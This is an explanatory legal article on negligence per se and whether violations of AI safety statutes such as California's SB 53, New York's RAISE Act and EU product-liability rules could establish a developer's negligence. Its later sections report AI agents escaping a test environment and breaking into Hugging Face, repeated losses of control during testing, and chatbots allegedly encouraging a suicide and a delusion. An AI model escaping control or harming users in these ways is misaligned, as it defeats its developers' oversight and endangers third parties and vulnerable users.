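# Negligence per se and AI safety statutes

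## How breaking a safety law can prove negligence

Negligence per se is a rule of American tort law, which lets injured people sue for civil wrongs. Under the rule, a defendant who broke a safety statute without an excuse was negligent as a matter of law, so a jury may not find the conduct reasonable. The rule applies only if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. Some American states have now passed safety statutes for AI developers, and only the attorney general can enforce some of them. Negligence per se is one way an injured person might still use such a statute in a lawsuit.

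A negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care (duty), fell below the care required (breach), and thereby caused (causation) a harm that the law compensates (damage). Negligence per se settles breach, but the claimant must still prove causation and damage. *What Does Law Have to Do With It?* (Kritchevsky, 2018) gives the example of a child who drowns in a hotel's unfenced pool. If state law required a fence, the judge tells the jurors that the law sets the standard, and they decide only whether the hotel broke the law and whether the violation caused the death. If fences were merely customary in the trade, the jurors weigh the custom with the other evidence and decide what a reasonable hotel would have done.

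### Two early cases

The limits of the rule come from an English case, *Gorris v. Scott* (1874). According to ICLR's law report, a shipowner who had contracted to carry sheep neglected an order, made under the Contagious Diseases (Animals) Act 1869, that required pens on board. The sea washed the sheep overboard. The court assumed that pens would have saved them, but their owner still lost because Parliament had wanted to stop disease from spreading between animals, not to keep them from drowning. Baron Pollock, one of the judges, was prepared to suppose that pens might help to keep animals on deck, but said "they were never intended for that purpose".

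Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, points out that *Gorris* was a case about breach of statutory duty, not negligence. English law treats such a breach as a separate tort, which exists only if Parliament intended it. American courts made statutory violations part of ordinary negligence law but kept the English limits.

The classic American statement of this rule comes from a New York case. One night in August 1915, a couple were driving a buggy toward Tarrytown without the lights that state law required. An oncoming car struck them on a curve and killed the husband. His widow sued the driver, Samuel Herzog, for straying from his side of the road. Herzog replied that the husband had been careless too, which at the time would have defeated her claim. The trial judge told the jurors that they could consider the missing lights but need not treat them as negligence, and they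 found for the widow.

In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), the New York Court of Appeals held that the instruction was wrong. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the unexcused omission of the lights was "negligence in itself", and that jurors had "no dispensing power" to relax a duty the statute imposed. This is the leading American case on the rule, and it applied the rule against the person who died. Cardozo was equally firm that a traveller without lights loses no damages unless their absence contributed to the collision. The court thought jurors could infer that it had, since the crash happened more than an hour after sundown and Herzog had not seen the buggy, but other lights on the road might have undercut that inference.

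### The rule in the two Restatements

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, publishes influential summaries of the common law called Restatements. Courts can choose whether to adopt them. The Institute's two modern versions of this rule give judges different amounts of freedom.

Section 286 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, opens with the words "The court may adopt". A court may take the requirements of a statute or regulation as the standard of reasonable conduct if their purpose covers four things:

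- a class of persons that includes the victim;
- the particular interest at stake, such as bodily safety;
- the kind of harm that resulted;
- the particular hazard that produced it.

CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a casebook chapter for law students, teaches the same four as a checklist. Yowell (1997), in *Judicial Discretion in Adopting Legislative Standards*, stresses the word "may". According to the Institute's commentary, a court is "under no compulsion" to accept a statute that passes the test, and might refuse an obsolete one, such as an unrepealed speed limit of six miles an hour. The drafters expected refusals to be infrequent.

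Section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) states the rule in mandatory terms. An actor who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the accident is of the kind the statute was designed to prevent (the type-of-harm test, as in *Gorris*) and the victim is among the people it was designed to protect (the class-of-persons test). The claimant has to prove the violation, and "statute" here includes regulations and local ordinances.

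That second test can defeat claims that look strong. In *McCarthy v. Weathervane Seafoods*, a 2011 case in the casebook chapter, a self-employed repairman fell from a ladder behind a New Hampshire restaurant. One of the ladder laws he relied on applied only to public employers, and another did not cover independent contractors working for private businesses. His negligence per se claim failed, but his ordinary negligence claim, about grease on the ground under the ladder, went forward.

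Section 15 lists five excuses. A violation is not negligence if:

- it was reasonable in light of the actor's childhood, physical disability or physical incapacitation;
- the actor took reasonable care in trying to comply;
- the actor neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the statute apply;
- the public presentation of the statute's requirements was confusing;
- compliance would have carried a greater risk of physical harm than violation.

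Yowell describes a Texas driver who came to a red arrow traffic signal, apparently the only one in the state's history, and thought it meant she could turn. A jury found her conduct reasonable, but an appeals court held her negligent as a matter of law. The Texas Supreme Court restored the jury's finding by interpreting the doctrine of excuse broadly.

The list of excuses does not include general reasonableness. None of the excuses would cover a developer that skipped a test required by statute because its engineers reasonably thought the model was harmless. The excuse for reasonable attempts to comply seems more likely to help a company facing a new and vaguely worded law, but it applies only if the company tried to comply.

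### How much a violation counts for

States disagree about how much an unexcused violation proves. By the Institute's count, which Kritchevsky cites, a "strong majority" follow the rule of *Martin v. Herzog*, under which such a violation conclusively proves breach.

California uses a rebuttable presumption: the court treats carelessness as proved unless the defendant disproves it. Under California's *Evidence Code section 669*, the presumption has four conditions: the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation; the violation proximately caused death or injury to person or property; the occurrence was of the kind the law was designed to prevent; and the victim belonged to the class the law was adopted to protect. Under the state's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), jurors normally decide the first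 two conditions and the judge decides the last two. The Council adds that the doctrine is a presumption within a negligence claim, not a separate cause of action.

California's presumption of negligence is rebuttable, but defendants have less room to rebut it than that label suggests. Apart from a special rule for children, a defendant must show the conduct that might be expected of an ordinarily prudent person "who desired to comply with the law", so evidence that the violation was a sensible choice is not enough. In its companion instruction on excuse, *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se*, the Council tells judges not to offer jurors the excuse of attempted compliance where the evidence shows no attempt. In practice, California's approach is close to the majority rule.

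Elsewhere a violation is only evidence of negligence, which jurors may accept or discount. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals took that approach to a building code in *Civic v. Signature Collision Centers* (2019), another case in the casebook chapter. A customer fell at a gap of two to three inches between a landing and a ramp. The trial judge let the jurors consider a code violation as evidence but refused to tell them it was conclusive, and the appeals court agreed.

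In New York, the effect of breaking a safety rule depends on who made it. Violating a state statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence per se, while violating a city ordinance is only evidence of negligence. Cardozo, then a judge on the New York Court of Appeals, noted in 1920 that critics found this distinction illogical, but it still stands. The same court's decision in *Yenem Corp. v 281 Broadway Holdings* (2012) shows how literally New York judges apply it. Developers dug 18 feet down beside a Manhattan building, which tilted by about nine inches. The city code required excavators to protect neighbouring buildings. The court gave that provision the force of a statute because it came almost unchanged from a state law of 1855, and held the developers liable regardless of how careful they had been. State regulations are treated like ordinances. In *Cruz v City of New York*, the judges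 refer to a standard jury instruction under which a breach of either is evidence of negligence. A claimant in New York would therefore be much better off if an AI safety duty were in the statute itself rather than in an agency's rules under it.

### Why courts borrow statutes

Legislatures often pass safety laws without considering damages. If a statute does give injured people a private right of action, meaning a right to sue under the statute itself, they don't need negligence per se. It is not obvious why a statute that doesn't mention civil liability should settle part of a civil case.

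The Institute's commentary to section 14, which Geistfeld quotes, gives three reasons for this rule. First, it would be awkward for a court to call conduct reasonable when the legislature has made it unlawful. Second, the legislature, unlike a single jury, represents the whole community. Third, separate juries judging the same recurring conduct produce unequal results, high costs and poor guidance. The third reason applies better to speed limits than to a law about a technology with little accident history.

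Geistfeld turns these reasons into a theory of common-law deference. In his view, judges in tort cases follow the statute out of respect for the legislature's role and because the legislature was better placed to make the policy decision, not because the statute binds them. He cites *Clinkscales v. Carver* (1943), in which the California Supreme Court wrote that a statutory standard determines civil liability "only because the court accepts it".

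The theory explains cases that the formal rule cannot. Many towns require owners to clear snow from the pavement, yet courts often reject claims by pedestrians who slip, though they are surely among the people the ordinance protects. In *Harned v. Dura Corp.* (1983), the Alaska Supreme Court erred, if anything, in the other direction. An air tank exploded and injured a man at his workplace. The tank did not meet a construction code that state law had incorporated. The manufacturer objected that the regulation protected people in places of public assembly, but the court let the injured man rely on it.

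Geistfeld's answer depends on whether the defendant already owed a duty at common law. He describes reasonable care as a comparison between B, the burden of a precaution, and PL, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Where the common law would recognise no duty without the statute, the statute defines both terms, so B is the burden of complying and PL includes only the risks that the statute regulates. The *Gorris* limits follow from that. Where a duty already existed, as a manufacturer's did in *Harned*, a court can accept the legislature's judgment about the precaution and still count other dangers that the precaution would have reduced. Anyone suing an AI developer would therefore do better to establish an ordinary duty of care first and then bring in the statute.

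Yowell surveys critics of this borrowing, who complain that a petty offence with a small fine can become the basis of ruinous damages. Kritchevsky would treat a violation only as evidence of negligence, unless the legislature plainly wanted more. She asks why a generalist legislature's view of safety should bind a jury when an expert standards body's view does not. Her question is fair, and the reply that legislatures have democratic authority is persuasive only where they actually considered the precaution at issue.

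### A violation that makes no difference

Breaking a safety law may not prove negligence even when the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The defendant in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926) practised as a chiropractor in New York without the medical licence that the law required. After nine treatments his patient was paralysed, and a jury awarded her $10,000. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial because the trial judge had let the jurors treat the missing licence as some evidence of negligence. Judge Irving Lehman reasoned that a licence confers no skill, and that a licensed practitioner who handled the patient's spine in the same way would have hurt her just as badly. She had to prove that the treatment itself fell short of professional standards.

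New York's legislature later changed the result for the unlicensed practice of medicine. Lehman's reasoning is still a useful warning that, under any law requiring a registration, a filing or a published document, the claimant has to connect the missing paperwork with the careless act that caused the damage.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

One court has let a negligence per se claim go forward against the maker of an AI chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, began using Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her negligence per se claim, one of many in the suit, alleged that the defendants had violated a Florida criminal statute on the sexual exploitation of children online. The statute forbids intentionally simulating sexual activity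 live over the internet while having reason to believe that a victim under 16 is watching.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss that claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The discussion takes up about a page of the 49-page order. The defendants argued that the complaint described no simulated sexual activity. The judge noted that it described several sexual exchanges between the boy and the characters, and that both sides had offered only conclusory statements on whether these counted as simulated sexual activity. She then concluded, without further analysis, that Garcia had stated a claim.

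The judge's discussion on that page omits most of the doctrine. The class-of-persons test seems easy to meet, given the boy's age. The type-of-harm test seems harder, because the legislature was concerned with sexual exploitation and the lawsuit was about a suicide, but the judge did not discuss that test. She also did not consider whether a company "intentionally" simulates anything when its software generates a reply. She analyzed duty separately from the statute, basing it on the defendants' release of a product whose foreseeable risks they could control.

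The *Garcia* order ruled on a motion to dismiss, where a court takes the claimant's factual allegations as true and asks only whether they make a plausible claim. It therefore did not establish that anyone had broken the Florida law, which is also a general criminal statute with no provisions on AI safety. This makes *Garcia* weak authority for using an AI safety statute to set the standard of care, though it does show that a claim of this type can survive a motion to dismiss.

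JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or, for good cause, reopen the case. No jury had considered whether the defendants violated the statute or whether a violation caused the boy's death.

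## Testing a state AI safety law as the basis of a claim

The Florida statute in *Garcia* was not about AI, but California and New York now have laws aimed at the companies that train the most powerful AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third such state. To use one of these laws in a negligence suit, an injured person would have to find a specific duty that the developer broke, pass the class-of-persons and type-of-harm tests, show that the law's enforcement clause does not bar the claim, and prove that the violation caused the injury.

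Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the law's duties apply to these large developers.

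Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, into law that December, with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* finds most of the definitions identical.

### A duty specific enough to break

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to:

- publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk;
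- comply with that framework;
- publish a report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments, by the time of release;
- report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's duties are nearly the same, but its ordinary deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours.

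The duty to comply with the framework is the most promising one for a claimant. A company that ignores its own safety policy does not normally break the law, but SB 53 makes the policy binding, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

But the company also writes the policy. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, and Gluck notes that neither state's law requires any specific test. Claimants have something definite to work with if the company's framework commits it to a named test before every release, but very little if the company promises only "appropriate evaluations."

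This also weakens the case for deferring to the legislature. Courts borrow statutes largely because a legislature has decided which precaution people should take, but here the legislature required companies only to follow their own frameworks. A judge could reasonably treat a company's violation of its framework as evidence of negligence, but not as negligence as a matter of law.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a different weakness. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. To find a violation of that duty, jurors would have had to decide whether the developer had been reasonably careful, as they do in any negligence case. The bill might have helped claimants establish that developers owe a duty to strangers, but it would have added little on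 breach. Its more concrete requirements, such as a full shutdown capability and a yearly independent audit, would have been easier to use.

An early New York State Senate print of the RAISE Act had the same circularity. It barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul's amendments removed that ban.

Even if the duty is clear, a claimant must prove that the developer broke it. Developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets or security, incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and neither state requires outside audits. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A claimant would probably have to get the evidence from the developer through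 the exchange of documents before trial.

### The people the law protects

SB 53 does not name a class of people it protects, so a court would look at its purpose. The law opens with findings that both sides could use.

A claimant would start with the finding that mandatory reporting is needed for "transparency and protection of the public", then cite the finding that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, unless developers use "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". Someone hurt by an uncontrolled model is a member of the public whom those precautions would have protected.

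The developer would reply that most of the findings concern information: public trust, whistleblowers, and the government's ability to monitor emerging risks. Under section 288 of the Restatement (Second), courts do not use a statute to set the standard of care if its only purpose is to protect the state's own interests, or rights that people hold only as members of the public. The duty to send confidential reports to an emergency office fits that description fairly well, but the duty to carry out promised safety measures does not, because those measures protect people directly.

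In the last finding of SB 53, the California Legislature declared that it intended to create more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A claimant could argue that the legislature expected developers to be careful and wrote the law on that basis, while a developer could argue that the legislature regulated transparency and left due care to other law. The developer's reading fits the words better, but it leaves developers subject to that other law, which is mainly ordinary negligence. The finding is therefore more useful for showing that developers owe a duty of care than for showing that a violation of SB 53 settles breach.

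### Accidents smaller than a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
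- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

If a model escapes control and injures one person, the developer would cite *Gorris v. Scott*. In that case, a statute required pens on ships to stop the spread of disease among animals. The owner of sheep that were washed overboard could not recover under the statute because it was not meant to prevent drowning. The developer would argue that the legislature was worried about disasters and left ordinary accidents to general tort law.

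*Gorris* can be distinguished because the harm there came from a different hazard than the one the statute addressed, while here the hazard is the same and only the number of victims is smaller. If a law required dam inspections to prevent floods that could destroy a town, and an uninspected dam failed and drowned one farmer, few judges would say that he had died from the wrong kind of harm. The figure of 50 describes the risk that a company has to manage, and that risk can materialise with fewer victims.

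A negligence per se claim is weaker if the model could never have caused a catastrophe. A developer's safety framework only has to address catastrophic risks, so a precaution in it may not have been relevant to a model that could do only modest damage. A claimant would want evidence that the same failure could have hurt many more people.

The wording of the reporting duty helps the claimant. A "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of victims. The term also covers the theft or unauthorised alteration of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, if someone is killed or hurt as a result. The legislature plainly had some single-victim accidents in mind when it wrote that duty. It is less clear that a court would apply the same reasoning to the framework duty, which refers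 only to catastrophic risk.

Other victims would have a much harder time basing a claim on SB 53. Garcia, for example, alleged that a chatbot encouraged her son toward suicide, and nothing on the law's list of catastrophic incidents resembles that harm.

The definitions can also exclude serious events in which nobody is hurt. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

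### Who may enforce the law

Legislatures have handled private lawsuits over AI in three ways. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, lets a person injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The RAISE Act, according to Gluck, expressly denies a private right of action. SB 53 neither grants nor expressly denies one. It provides that a civil penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General", and it has no clause on damages for injured people.

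A claimant would argue that this restriction covers only penalties. The claim is for negligence, which existed long before SB 53, and it uses the statute only to measure the developer's conduct. SB 53 also provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and existing law in 2025 included California's presumption of negligence.

The developer would argue that this effectively gives claimants the private right to sue that the legislature withheld. SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, so its drafters knew how to authorise private suits. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which includes a right to damages. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the final version of SB 53 had traded away liability provisions after industry lobbying. A jury award could also be many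 times SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

Courts have disagreed about this in other fields. A clause in the federal Occupational Safety and Health Act provides that the Act does not "enlarge or diminish or affect in any other manner" common-law rights and liabilities for workplace injuries. In *Melerine v. Avondale Shipyards* (1981), a federal appeals court held that the safety regulations protected only an employer's own employees, so a worker employed by someone else could not use them for negligence per se. Three years later, in *Teal v. E.I. DuPont de Nemours*, another appeals court let a contractor's employee who had fallen from a ladder at a DuPont plant use them for negligence per se. The courts disagreed about who belonged to the protected class, but neither treated public enforcement as an automatic bar. SB 53's clause is more favorable to claimants than the federal one because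 it preserves existing remedies without disclaiming any intention to enlarge them.

Data breach cases have tested the enforcement argument more directly. Customers whose data was stolen have relied on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices and which only the Commission can enforce. In *In re SuperValu* (2019), a federal appeals court applying Illinois law refused to base a negligence duty on section 5, because Congress had left enforcement to the Commission. But the same year, a federal judge in Georgia allowed a negligence per se claim based on section 5 against the credit bureau Equifax. In 2023 a federal judge in California let young users of social media pursue negligence per se claims based partly on the federal children's online privacy law, which also gives them no right to sue.

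In *Sierra-Bay Federal Land Bank Association v. Superior Court* (1991), a California appeals court explained that the presumption of negligence cannot create a duty where none exists. On that approach, the claimant has the better argument under SB 53 if the developer already owed the victim a duty of care. A claim that also relies on SB 53 for the duty looks much more like private enforcement of the statute.

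The RAISE Act is harder for claimants. Its clause denying a private right of action can be read to bar only suits brought under the Act itself. Another clause preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for "any alleged harm, injury, or damage". Claimants could cite it as evidence that legislators expected lawsuits over injuries, but it could equally apply in a penalty case, where the amount of the penalty depends on severity. A New York judge who wanted to respect the legislature's choice would have good grounds to refuse to apply negligence per se.

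One pending case raises the enforcement argument about a different AI law. Michael Lines survived an overdose in March 2025 after weeks of conversations in which, he alleges, ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) invokes a California statute that forbids AI systems from implying that a licensed health professional is providing their advice. Administrative authorities enforce that statute, but Lines's lawyers argue that this doesn't matter because the presumption of negligence "operates independently" of any private right of action.

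The argument is sound within its limits, but this case is an awkward test of it. The statute took effect in January 2026, nine months after the overdose. The complaint also relies on the older ban on practising medicine without a licence, which is open to the objection from *Brown v. Shyne* that lacking a licence does not itself hurt anyone. The examples of medical advice in that part of the complaint concern nerve pain and medication, while the injury followed a religious delusion. Lines's ordinary negligence and product liability claims don't depend on this argument.

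### A skipped test and a late report

Causation is easiest to see in a hypothetical case. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to test each new model, before release, for the ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help. The company is in a hurry and skips the test. A customer later uses the model to run an automated agent, which breaks into a hospital's network and disables it, injuring twelve patients.

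The violation is clear, and an unsupervised cyberattack is on SB 53's list. Twelve victims are far fewer than 50, but an agent that can disable one hospital might well disable many, so the patients have a reasonable argument on type of harm. Even if the judge accepts negligence per se, they still have to prove that running the test would have prevented their injuries. They would need to show that:

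- the test would have revealed the dangerous ability;
- the developer would then have delayed the release or added safeguards;
- the delay or safeguards would have stopped this attack.

The claimants have one advantage over the widow in *Martin v. Herzog*. Nobody could replay that collision with the lamps lit, but an expert can run the missing test if the developer still has the model. If the model passes, the violation probably made no difference. If it fails, the next question is what the company would have done with that result. The answer is nearly settled if the company's framework forbids release after a failed test. If the framework only requires that senior managers receive the result, the claimants would have to look at how those managers treated bad results for earlier models.

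Late reports are much harder to connect with an injury. Suppose a developer discovers on day 0 that it lost control of a model and that the model injured someone. The report is due by day 15. The same model injures a second person on day 30, and the developer files the report on day 40.

The company was violating SB 53 when the second injury occurred, and the injury arguably falls within the purpose of the reporting duty. But the claimant must show what a report on day 15 would have changed. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports and may pass them to other agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to shut a model down. The report would not have been a public record, so the victim would probably not have seen it. The claim fails on causation unless there is evidence that officials would have intervened in the 15 days between that deadline and the injury. Under New York's 72-hour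 deadline, the report would have been 27 days overdue, but the claimant would still need evidence that officials would have intervened.

The result could be different if the developer knew on day 0 that someone was in imminent danger. It would have had to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and a prompt warning to the police might well have protected the second victim. Otherwise, the better claim is ordinary negligence, for continuing to run a model the company knew had already hurt someone.

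New York's registration rule requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contact details before they operate a frontier model. It would be an even weaker basis for damages. A claimant who relied on a missing form would face the same problem as the patient in *Brown v. Shyne*, where the practitioner's lack of a license did not itself cause the injury.

### California's suit against OpenAI

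In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

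The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice, including violations of other statutes. One allegation, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", closely resembles a claim that it breached SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, though an internal policy is not necessarily part of that framework.

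The remedies may explain the choice. The state can seek civil penalties under SB 53, but Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he challenges. He doesn't need to show that OpenAI was negligent toward any particular victim, so he could win without a ruling on whether a violation of SB 53 establishes breach.

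## The European route through product liability

The nearest European counterpart to negligence per se is in product liability law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. If the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that damage, the court presumes the defect. The EU's 27 member states must bring their own laws into line with the directive by 9 December 2026.

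### Software as a product

Under the European Union's previous directive, from 1985, it was unclear whether software was a product. Its replacement, the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), cited here as it stood shortly before publication, expressly includes software in the definition. Recital 13, part of the directive's explanatory opening, counts AI systems as software, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and treats their providers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its supplier acts outside any commercial activity, so a company that gives away a model as part of its business would probably be covered.

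The same recital excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A developer who was sued over a chatbot's harmful advice would cite that case. The claimant would answer that the newspaper only carried someone else's advice, while a chatbot's software generates the advice itself. The claimant seems to have the better argument, but no court has yet applied the new directive.

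Compensation covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally.

Only human beings can claim compensation, so a company could not claim if an AI agent broke into its servers. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves.

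The product must also have reached the EU market or gone into service there. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A developer that tests a model only in an American laboratory has a complete defence under Article 11 if the model escapes, however badly the developer ran the test. California's SB 53, by contrast, covers some dangers from a developer's internal use of its models.

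### From a broken rule to a presumed defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after its release. Article 10(2)(b) offers the claimant a shortcut with four conditions:

1. EU or national law contains a product safety requirement.
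2. The requirement is mandatory.
3. It is "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered" by the victim.
4. The product does not comply with it.

The claimant has to demonstrate non-compliance. The court then presumes that the product was defective, and the defendant may try to rebut the presumption.

The third condition resembles the American type-of-harm test, and the owner of the drowned sheep in *Gorris v. Scott* would fail it too. There is no separate class-of-persons test, but a court would find it hard to decide what risk a rule addresses without asking who faces that risk.

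The main difference is that negligence per se treats a violation as proof of carelessness, while the European route is concerned with whether the product was defective. A reasonable attempt to comply can therefore excuse a violation under negligence per se, but it doesn't help a European manufacturer, which has to show that the product was safe enough despite the violation. That may be difficult, since Article 7 defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety "required under Union or national law". The most likely rebuttal is that the violation did not affect safety.

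Recital 46 gives the example of a product that lacks the legally required means to log its own operation. The European Union's legislators wanted courts to presume such a product defective, presumably because the victim needs the log to find out what went wrong. This is generous to claimants, because a missing log does not itself injure anyone, any more than the missing licence did in *Brown v. Shyne*.

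The claimant must still prove causation, but a presumption may help there as well. Under Article 10(3), the court presumes a causal link once it has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. According to the recitals, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, but there will be few for new AI systems. The text also leaves unclear whether a presumed defect counts as established.

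Article 10(4) may matter more for AI. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a claimant can have the court presume it by showing that it is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and adds that the claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to establish this difficulty.

In the earlier hypothetical, a customer's agent disabled a hospital's network after the developer had skipped a test. Under the Directive, the injured patients would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused their injuries, but not what the developer would have done with the test result. The customer's part in the attack would not reduce the developer's liability to the patients, because Article 13 does not allow a reduction where a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage.

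Developers keep one potentially important defence. They escape liability if they prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while they controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, even if the company was unaware of it. A published evaluation that revealed the same behaviour in a similar model would therefore seriously weaken this defence. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm it causes.

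### Getting the developer's records

Victims rarely have the documents that would show a violation. Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying its evidence. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents.

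If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. This matters most in countries where litigants have had little access to each other's files. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, notes that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty to disclose goes beyond the country's existing rules.

### Which AI Act duties count

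The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the obvious source of mandatory requirements. It has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which it defines by their use, and for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

The high-risk requirements fit Article 10(2)(b) well. They cover risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and the Act imposes most of them on the system itself. A court can therefore apply the Directive's test, which is whether the product complies. The purpose condition will still exclude some claims. A rule against biased training data may protect job applicants from discrimination, but discrimination alone is not damage under the Directive. Many high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, seldom cause physical injury. The presumption would be more useful in claims about a system that sorts emergency patients by urgency.

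The duties of general-purpose model providers are much harder to classify. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. A copyright policy does not protect anyone from injury, but technical documentation might if a company building on the model needed it to use the model safely.

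Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines systemic risk partly by a model's possible effects on public health and safety across the EU market.

These duties are arguably product safety requirements because of their purpose. The Directive counts software as a product, and a duty to mitigate risks to public safety looks like a safety rule. It would also be odd if a missing log in a modest high-risk system led to a presumption of defect but unmitigated dangers in the most powerful models did not.

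The contrary argument is that, as worded, Article 55 governs what providers do, while the Directive's test is whether the product complies. Skipping an evaluation is a failure by the company, but the model might have passed. A defendant could add that Article 55 concerns large-scale harm, much as a developer would point to SB 53's threshold of 50 victims.

A sensible court might distinguish among the duties in Article 55. Inadequate cybersecurity is a property of the model and its infrastructure, and an unmitigated dangerous capability arguably is too, but a late incident report is not. Even if a duty fails the test for the presumption, a court could still weigh it among the circumstances under Article 7.

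Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that anyone who substantially modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its manufacturer under the Directive. They want the same modification to make a company both a new provider under the AI Act and a new manufacturer under the Directive. That would make it easier to identify whom to sue, but they stress that regulatory compliance and liability are different questions.

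### The dates don't line up

The new liability rules take effect before many of the safety requirements that could trigger the presumption. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that an amendment to the AI Act had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| AI Act duties for new general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025 |
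| New Product Liability Directive | To products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 | From 2 August 2027 |
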